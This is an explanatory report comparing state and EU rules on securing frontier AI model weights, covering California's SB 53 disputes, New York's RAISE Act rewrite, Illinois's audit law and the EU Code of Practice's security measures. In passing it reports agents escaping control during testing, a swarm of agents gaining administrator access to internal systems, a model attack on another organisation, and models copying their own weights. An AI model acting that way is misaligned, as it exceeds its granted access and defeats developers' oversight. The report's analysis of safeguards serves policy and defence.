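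In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. Many of those measures would also hinder a human thief.

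OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the change. It said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research at great cost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites the view that such rules could protect the company's lead, because competitors might find the costs harder to absorb. Both motives may be real, since a company that has already paid for better security loses little if its rivals have to pay too.

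The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had complied with the existing law. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case, so whether OpenAI broke the law remains unsettled. Outsiders can help enforce the law by noticing that a document is missing, but they can't tell from a website whether a developer is storing its weights less carefully than it promised.

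On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its models' attacks on other organisations (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that a swarm of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which bears directly on the security of weights. No court has yet tested these claims.

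The complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, which penalises a company that fails to follow its framework. Unlike SB 53, the older laws do not depend on what OpenAI chose to put in its framework. They also allow a court to order changes, whereas SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty. SB 53 may still play a part, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another statute.

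The complaint also shows how hard it is to verify a company's account. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, even the state's chief law officer struggled to find out what had happened inside the company.

### Moves towards audits and state standards

Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations. A company that undergoes a review can cite it in court if it is later sued over harm, though the review does not settle liability. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. The two laws may produce a supply of qualified auditors, which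 any later audit requirement would need.

On 18 September, Newsom went further. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he told officials to study whether large frontier developers should have independent verifiers working inside their laboratories, and whether those verifiers should check the companies' safety frameworks. Officials were also told to study a "kill switch" for frontier models and a broader definition of critical safety incidents that would include the recent losses of control. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

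Two months later, the officials responded by recommending that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They also proposed wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature adopted all of this, California would have moved from requiring disclosure to prescribing standards in little more than a year.

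These recommendations are not yet binding. The baseline could include a required level of protection for weights, or it could focus on testing and shutdown and leave the security clause as it is. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass, unless two thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date. For now, developers in California still set their own security requirements.

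## New York's RAISE Act: from required protections to the California model

On 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the New York legislature passed a bill that set a standard for how well developers must protect their models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December as the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely and drops the security standard. Unlike SB 53, it also creates a state office with broad power to make rules.

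### The bill that passed in June 2025

Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* says SB 1047 inspired it, and the resemblance was close. The first version, available on the New York State Senate's website, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted documents. Developers could not punish employees, or contractors who worked on risk, for reporting a danger of critical harm. The maximum penalty was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, rising to 15% for later violations.

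By June the legislature had removed the audit and the employee protections. It had also replaced the percentage-based caps on penalties with fixed caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power for training, the cap on a first penalty fell from $50 million to $10 million.

The security duty remained almost unchanged in the text that both houses passed, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths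 or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

The developer wrote its own plan, as under SB 53, but the plan had to contain reasonable protections. Suppose a company protects its weights only against ordinary criminals, discloses this in its plan and follows the plan. It would comply with SB 53, but under the June bill New York's attorney general could have argued that the plan was too weak for a model that foreign spies would want. The bill did not define "sophisticated actors" and, unlike SB 1047, did not mention advanced persistent threats, so a court would have had to decide how capable an attacker the company should have planned for.

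New York's duty also applied later in a model's development than the one in SB 1047, which required protections before training began. A company could have trained and tested its first frontier model before this clause required it to protect the weights. The delay mattered less for later models, because the protocol had to cover every frontier model the company controlled.

A developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's emergency services about the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Gounardes's office gave a stolen model as an example of a reportable incident in its announcement of the vote, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (New York State Senate). The attorney general could read a nearly unredacted copy of a developer's protocol on request, and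 could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

### How Hochul got the bill rewritten

A New York governor cannot edit a bill that the legislature has passed, but can sign it on the understanding that legislators will change it early the next year. Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, so the text she signed in December was the same one the legislature passed in June. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025) lists no amendment between the two dates.

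This has made accounts of the act confusing. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* noted that the act still allowed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, while Hochul's press release announced $1 million and $3 million. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, analysed the agreed changes instead of the statute "as literally enacted".

The signed text was due to take effect after 90 days, on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. On a literal reading, the stricter law was in force for about a week, though there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it.

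According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Governor Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. She treated this as her best offer, the legislators would not accept it, and the talks seemed stuck for a time.

Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The complaint has some force for the security clause, since "reasonable" leaves much for courts to decide. The legislature could have addressed it by specifying the protections or the attackers they should stop, but the rewrite removed the standard instead. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California as a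 step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

| | Introduced in March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 and signed in December | Amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Carry out a plan that describes reasonable protections | Carry out a plan that describes reasonable protections | Publish and follow a plan that describes in detail how the company secures unreleased weights |
| Does it name sophisticated attackers? | Yes | Yes | No |
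| Must a developer report a theft of weights that injured nobody? | If it shows increased risk of critical harm | If it shows increased risk of critical harm | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 5% of computing costs for training | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | 15% of computing costs for training | $30 million | $3 million |
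| Who needs a security plan | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

The sponsors improved on Hochul's opening offer. They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, in place of SB 53's 15 days, and it runs from when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. A developer's plan must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. The sponsors also obtained a new oversight office with wider powers than California's. Bores, whose later run for Congress drew heavy spending by industry-backed groups, said the deal proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

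The amendment removed the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also removed the test based on computing costs, which would have covered companies that had raised billions from investors but earned little. City & State notes that the test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model must now report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it doesn't need a security plan until its revenue passes $500 million.

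### What the rewrite changed for model weights

The faster deadline does little for the security of weights, because a theft will seldom trigger it. The final text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. As in California, a company therefore doesn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights unless it knows of a resulting injury. Under the text signed in December, it would probably have had to report the theft within three days.

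The narrower definition also affects what developers must report when models break out of tests. The earlier text covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under that text, OpenAI would probably have had to tell New York about its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. California decided that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and New York's new wording presumably would not cover it either.

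The RAISE Act's words "in detail" may matter more than the deadline. SB 53 lets a company publish only a general description of its security, but New York's attorney general could argue that such a description is not a compliant plan, and failing to publish a compliant plan carries a penalty. The company may redact details much as in California, but investigators who obtained the full text could compare its specific promises with what the company's staff did.

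Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, however, says the two states mandate identical frameworks. The ten topics are the same, and a court might decide that a couple of changed words add little.

The new penalty caps are a tenth of the old ones. The act also no longer expressly lets the attorney general seek a court order, although other laws remain available. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that concealed a critical safety incident would be breaking the law but apparently would not face the attorney general's penalties under the act.

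### A regulator with power to make rules

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) sits in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade, and suggests it may seek a similar role in AI.

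The department's rules for financial companies are much more specific than anything in the RAISE Act. For example, they require multifactor login, regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. They do not apply to AI developers as such, but the department has staff who know how to examine a company's security and recognise a weak answer. A later section covers the rules' effect on spending.

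The department had also told the banks and insurers it already supervises that the launch of a powerful model can be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". It may also consider extra reporting and publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. DIGIT could use these powers to specify how much a framework must say about protecting weights, and to demand the full version rather than the redacted one. That would give the state back some of the access the attorney general lost in the rewrite.

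DIGIT might even require developers to report thefts that have injured nobody. A developer would answer that the legislature deliberately left those thefts out of the definition of a critical safety incident, and a court might agree. DIGIT would argue that the act allows additional reporting that serves safety and transparency and does not limit it to critical safety incidents.

A rule that set a minimum level of protection would be harder to defend, because the extra powers concern reporting and publication, and the act contains no minimum for a rule to implement. DIGIT can probably require developers to disclose more about their security, but probably can't require them to strengthen it.

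Registration gives the office another source of information. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, along with "all the information required by the office". DIGIT could perhaps use that phrase to ask about security. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

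DIGIT may pass incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risks to other government bodies. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could share these documents securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. Placing DIGIT in a financial regulator might therefore help states that have no AI office of their own, though sharing reports does not help with thefts that developers never had to report.

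DIGIT is still small and very new. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, September 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). By early December it did not appear to have proposed any rule on model security.

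DIGIT can impose the registration penalties, but only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own security plan. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, for which she was still hiring. Neither office can yet enforce a security plan under the amended act.

### Whether any outside audit survived

The final text of the RAISE Act does not require an outside audit, although accounts of the act disagree about this. Only the March 2025 version of the bill included the requirement, which was gone by the time the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

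Two passages in the final text may explain the confusion. One requires a developer's plan to describe how the company handles "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The other requires the transparency report for each new model to state how far third-party evaluators were involved, and a company could apparently answer that they were not involved at all. Neither passage requires a developer to hire anyone to check whether its staff follow the security plan.

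Gounardes tried to restore the audit with a new bill in May 2026. According to the bill's memo, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, developers must follow their plans but "no mechanism exists to verify that they are actually doing so". The memo also says that the attorney general may lack the resources to investigate every company, and that a developer has a reason to cut corners if it thinks its rivals are doing so.

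Under the proposal, each large frontier developer would hire a verifier every year to check whether it had followed its framework and whether its redactions were lawful. The verifier would see the unredacted plan, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. Until 2029, the developer could choose any verifier that had no financial tie to it, and after that only one accredited by DIGIT.

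The verifier would publish a summary, and the state could inspect the full report. The verifier would still measure a developer against its own promises, so a developer with a weak plan could pass. Jordan Wright sponsors a matching bill in the Assembly, but neither bill has left committee.

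## Illinois's SB 315: a yearly outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it follows California's SB 53, but Illinois added a yearly audit of every large frontier developer by an outside body. Advocates had pushed unsuccessfully for audits in California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

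The rest of the act resembles the two earlier laws. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a developer's framework to cover the same ten topics as in California, including how the company secures unreleased model weights. The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" them, without the detail that New York requires. The act also uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a company does not have to report a theft of weights that has injured nobody. Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, its registration of large developers and its fees to pay for oversight. The state's emergency management agency administers the act but lacks the general rulemaking power that New York gave DIGIT.

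### How the audit works

A large frontier developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also earns consulting fees from the developer could conduct the audit.

The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the safety of frontier models. The act doesn't require a licence or mention expertise in computer security. A firm that is good at testing whether chatbots will help people build weapons might therefore qualify without knowing much about how spies break into networks, though it would be hard for a developer to call that firm competent to check the developer's security clause.

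The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted version of everything the developer has published under the act. This is the main improvement on SB 53 for the security of weights, because a developer may redact the details of its defences from the public version. "Materials" presumably covers access logs and internal policies, but the act does not expressly entitle the auditor to interview engineers or to test the defences by trying to break in.

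The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires developers to write and follow a framework, bans misleading statements and sets rules for redactions. The auditor would check whether the framework describes how the developer secures model weights, whether staff follow those practices, and whether the company has told the truth about them. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to examine them.

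The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. The report also lists the audit staff, their methods, the kind of information they saw and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

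Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. An investigator would probably need a subpoena to get the full text, as under SB 53.

The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The act doesn't specify which model, so a company that always has a frontier model deployed may have to keep every report indefinitely.

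The audit could also reveal some unreported thefts. Suppose a spy copies a company's weights through a contractor's account, although the company's framework says contractors have no access. The company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. But an auditor who found the account would probably have to describe it as a material deviation. Unless the company could justify redacting that passage, the attorney general would at least learn that something had gone wrong.

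### A weak plan can pass

The auditor judges whether the developer followed its own plan, not whether the plan is strong enough. Suppose a company called Alder promises in its framework to protect its weights against ordinary criminals. It keeps them on company servers, lets 800 employees read them and has an outside firm review its security once a year, all as the framework says. Suppose another company, Birch, promises hardware limits on outgoing data at all five of its data centres, a measure that RAND places at SL4, but has installed them at only four. Alder passes its audit. Birch's auditor would probably have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty, even though a foreign intelligence service would find Alder's weights much easier to steal.

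Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the bill, acknowledged this limit when it was signed. Wisor told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company might do everything in its framework and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world". Wisor wanted outside experts to evaluate the risks themselves as the next step.

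The auditor's recommendations do not address the quality of the company's security, because they concern how the company can comply better with the act. The assessment of internal controls comes closer to doing so. For example, an auditor might report that Alder's head of security has no power to refuse a request for access, and readers would learn something about both compliance and the quality of the protection.

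The audit's usefulness depends heavily on how specific the frameworks are. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that several developers' frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit. SB 53 already gave companies a reason to promise little, and the audit may strengthen it by making them more likely to be caught breaking a precise promise. Birch's lawyers would have good reason to replace "all five data centres" with "appropriate technical measures". An auditor could write in the public report that the framework left little to test, but the act doesn't require that. The NYU centre wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework, which would remove much of the temptation to keep frameworks vague.

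### Penalties and start dates

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as in New York. Only the attorney general can sue, and only a developer that breaks its own framework, makes a misleading statement, fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report a critical safety incident or skips the audit is liable. An unfavorable audit report brings no automatic penalty, so the attorney general would still have to prove the underlying violation in court. The act has no penalty for careless auditors.

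The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do its registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The framework duty starts a year later, and Section 10(a) introduces it with the words "Beginning January 1, 2028". The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the law firm Wilson Sonsini distinguish the two dates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for the act as a whole, while Dougherty gives 1 January 2028.

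The later date for frameworks makes little practical difference, because California already requires the same companies to publish and follow one. The delay matters more for the audit. The act doesn't require developers to let an outsider check their security until 2028, and it sets no deadline for finishing the first report.

### How the bill passed

SB 315 had been idle for more than a year when State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments to it on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to none on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. All five opponents were Republicans, but other Republicans co-sponsored the bill. Daniel Didech, a Democrat, led the bill in the House. His earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also included outside audits of large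 frontier developers.

The audit clause improved during those two weeks. On 13 May the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill "would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Edly-Allen then added the rules on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the report and the protection of confidential material. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) traces the amendments to requests from the emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments also moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. Curran became a chief co-sponsor on the day the House voted.

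### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported an audit

In 2025 the California legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53 to placate industry opponents. A year later the two best-known frontier developers endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which required audits sooner than the California draft would have.

Anthropic's support is less surprising, since the company had also backed SB 53. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was supporting another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required published safety plans and incident reports. According to the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said after the House vote on SB 315 that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful. He also said he hoped other states and the federal government would build on the Illinois law.

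OpenAI had to change its position more. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) argued that national bodies could carry out safety reviews and testing "that a state simply cannot do". In early 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, later called the company's blanket support for that bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

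Lehane's stated reason for backing SB 315 was that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI wanted several large states to pass matching laws that would together amount to a national standard, a plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), Lehane said that these states would regulate anyway, so the only question was how, and that a role for government would give the public more confidence in the technology. By July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) listed independent audits among the core elements that every state should adopt.

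This explains why OpenAI wanted a law in Illinois, but not why it accepted the audit, which made the Illinois law different from the other two. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had clashed with the company over SB 53, told Politico that he would have expected it to ask Illinois to leave audits out. The audit's modest scope probably helped. The developer chooses a private firm to test it against its own written promises, and the state reviews no models. OpenAI could therefore support the audit and still argue that states lack the expertise. Its large rivals would also have to pay for audits.

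### Objections to the audit

The audit requirement applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A hypothetical $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered about 0.2% of its revenue. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers or none. He said that $500 million will soon be an ordinary revenue for an AI company, and that small firms that adapt someone else's frontier model could also count as frontier developers. Those firms would still not need an audit until their revenue passed the threshold.

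The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed or criticised the audit requirement. Ninia Linero of TechNet told senators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist yet for frontier AI.

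The NYU centre answers that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand that brings auditors into the business. It also says that checking compliance with a published plan is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. This is a good argument for the security clause if the plan is specific, since an auditor doesn't need a theory of AI risk to find out whether two people approved each request for access to the weights. The argument is weaker if the plan only promises "appropriate" protection, because the auditor would then have to make the subjective judgement that Linero described.

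A small supply of auditors could also weaken their independence. The law bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, and an audit firm with only a handful of possible clients would be reluctant to lose one. Illinois has no accreditation scheme that might counter this pressure. The NYU centre suggests that the emergency management agency could at least publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

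Information could also leak through the audit itself. An auditor who has read a developer's unredacted security plan knows where its defences are weak, and a spy may find the auditor an easier target than the developer. Critics of SB 1047 made the same objection. To reduce this risk, the Illinois act lets a developer require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, forbid notes and copies, and impose confidentiality. It also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from the state's freedom of information law if the state receives them. The auditor should rarely need to handle the weights, since logs and settings show who can access them.

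These precautions probably reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but a developer could also use them to obstruct the audit. An auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of access records with a written policy. The act guarantees access to whatever is "reasonably necessary", but it names nobody to settle disputes about what that means during the audit.

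## The EU Code of Practice: a detailed list of security measures

Unlike the laws of California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act directly requires developers to protect their models. Under Article 55, any company that provides a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This includes American developers if they offer such a model on the European market. The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

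In July 2025, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, added detail to the vague requirement of "adequate" security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign must prepare for at least two kinds of attacker and meet 25 security objectives, such as keeping a registry of every copy of the weights and screening staff.

### A binding duty and a voluntary code

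Systemic risk roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. Revenue makes no difference, so a well-funded start-up with few customers would also have to protect its weights.

A company that signs the Code can use it to show the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, that it is meeting Article 55. Under the Code's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies may instead show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

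The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

Article 55 still binds Meta. Because Meta has not signed the Code, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own choice of protections is adequate. Christoph notes that the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect to receive more requests for information and to answer them in more detail.

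The act gives developers until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to work out which of their models the AI Office can already act on. The extra time probably matters little for security, because developers replace their best models so quickly that few of the models most worth stealing are that old.

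### The developer chooses which attackers to stop

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory must define a Security Goal, a statement of which attackers its protections should stop. The company writes the goal itself, much as it writes its own security plan in California, but the goal must cover at least "non-state external threats", insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The company must consider both what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later when it sets the goal.

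The Code defines non-state external attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but start with no access to the company. This closely follows RAND's definition of its third grade of attacker, the one that SL3 should stop. Under the Code, insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights.

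This minimum does not include foreign intelligence services, so a company has to prepare for them only if they are among the "other expected threat actors". A developer whose model can break the encryption that protects banks could hardly claim to expect no interest from spies. But a company that names spies in its Security Goal must protect its weights against them, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems able to do yet. Developers therefore have a reason to describe the attackers they expect as narrowly as they can.

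The Code's minimum may already be a problem for Anthropic, which conceded in August 2026 that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders. The Code's definition of insider threats makes no exception for sophisticated ones. Anthropic could reply that the Code only requires "appropriate" measures and that no company can stop every insider. The AI Office would then have to decide how much protection is enough. The word "adequate" left the same question open, but the Code at least describes the attackers in dispute.

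The duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. It therefore covers a model that customers can use only through a chatbot. California's law is somewhat unclear on that case because it uses the word "unreleased". The developer must start protecting the model during development, but may introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable.

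### An exemption for outclassed models

A developer doesn't have to secure a model under Commitment 6 if anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a developer might be able to stop applying the commitment to a leading model after about a year.

The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models. Suppose a closed model is worse than the best downloadable one at mathematics and writing but better at finding flaws in software. Its developer might call it inferior overall, but a criminal would still want it for finding those flaws. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which suggests that the developer should keep protecting this model. A clearer rule would require comparing the models on each dangerous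 capability separately.

The exemption also makes less sense for tampering than for theft. An older model may still serve millions of customers, and a saboteur who planted a hidden flaw in it could harm them no matter how good the open-weight alternatives were. Yet the exemption lifts all of Commitment 6, including the measures against sabotage. The AI Office could still argue that Article 55 itself requires some protection.

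### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 divides the 25 objectives into five groups and names at least one measure for each objective. The measures address threats such as a rival bribing an engineer to copy a model's weights.

Any careful office might adopt the general measures: multifactor login, strong passwords, a separate network for guests, filters for suspicious emails, a policy on removable media and regular software updates. The company should also use a "zero trust" design, which keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside the network. These measures mainly hinder outsiders. The engineer has a valid account, so the removable media policy is probably the most relevant, as it could forbid leaving with a hard drive.

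A second group of measures protects the weights in storage, in transit and in use. The company must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds a copy. If the engineer copies weights to a machine the company doesn't manage, the system should raise an alert. The company must also encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a thief couldn't guess it and would try to steal it instead. The Code therefore requires companies to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to resist tampering.

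A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which exposes them to theft. Under the Code, the company may decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into memory that does not keep its contents. The Code also lists confidential computing, but only "as appropriate". This technique uses hardware to isolate data from the rest of the machine even while the data is in use. The same group of measures requires the company to admit only necessary staff to its data centres and regularly inspect the centres for unauthorised people and devices.

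The Code also covers the software interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights. The developer must authorise only the people and software that need access, and check those permissions at least every six months. It must also review the interfaces for flaws and harden them, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. If a hypothetical model's weights took up two terabytes, an engineer could steal them all in about 33 minutes under a limit of one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take about 23 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. The Code sets no maximum rate, so the protection depends on the limit the developer chooses.

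Some staff may need access that bypasses these restrictions. The developer must limit how many people have it, but the Code again gives no figure, so each company has to set its own limit. RAND's experts disagreed about what that limit should be.

To guard against insiders, the Code requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to the weights or to the systems that control access to them. Staff must also learn to recognise and report insider threats. A background check would miss an engineer who took a rival's bribe after being hired, but a trained colleague might notice something odd. To guard against the models themselves, the developer must run them in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The developer must also check training data for signs of tampering.

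The final group of measures tests whether the others work. It includes authorised attempts to break in, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and "periodic personnel integrity testing", which could mean sending a fake recruiter to offer an engineer money. The company must also run monitoring software on all its networks and devices and have a security team respond to the alerts.

The Code also lists regular reviews by independent outsiders, but that objective applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large developer with its own security department could say that its expertise is adequate and skip them. Illinois will require an outside audit every year from 2028, regardless of the company's internal expertise. However, an Illinois auditor will check whether the company kept its promises, while a reviewer under the Code would assess whether its protections could stop the attackers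 in the Security Goal, which is closer to what campaigners want to know.

### Substitute measures and a confidential report

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement to the AI Office. For example, it might keep its encryption keys on a dedicated, guarded machine instead of a Trusted Platform Module, as long as this still prevents unauthorised access to stored weights.

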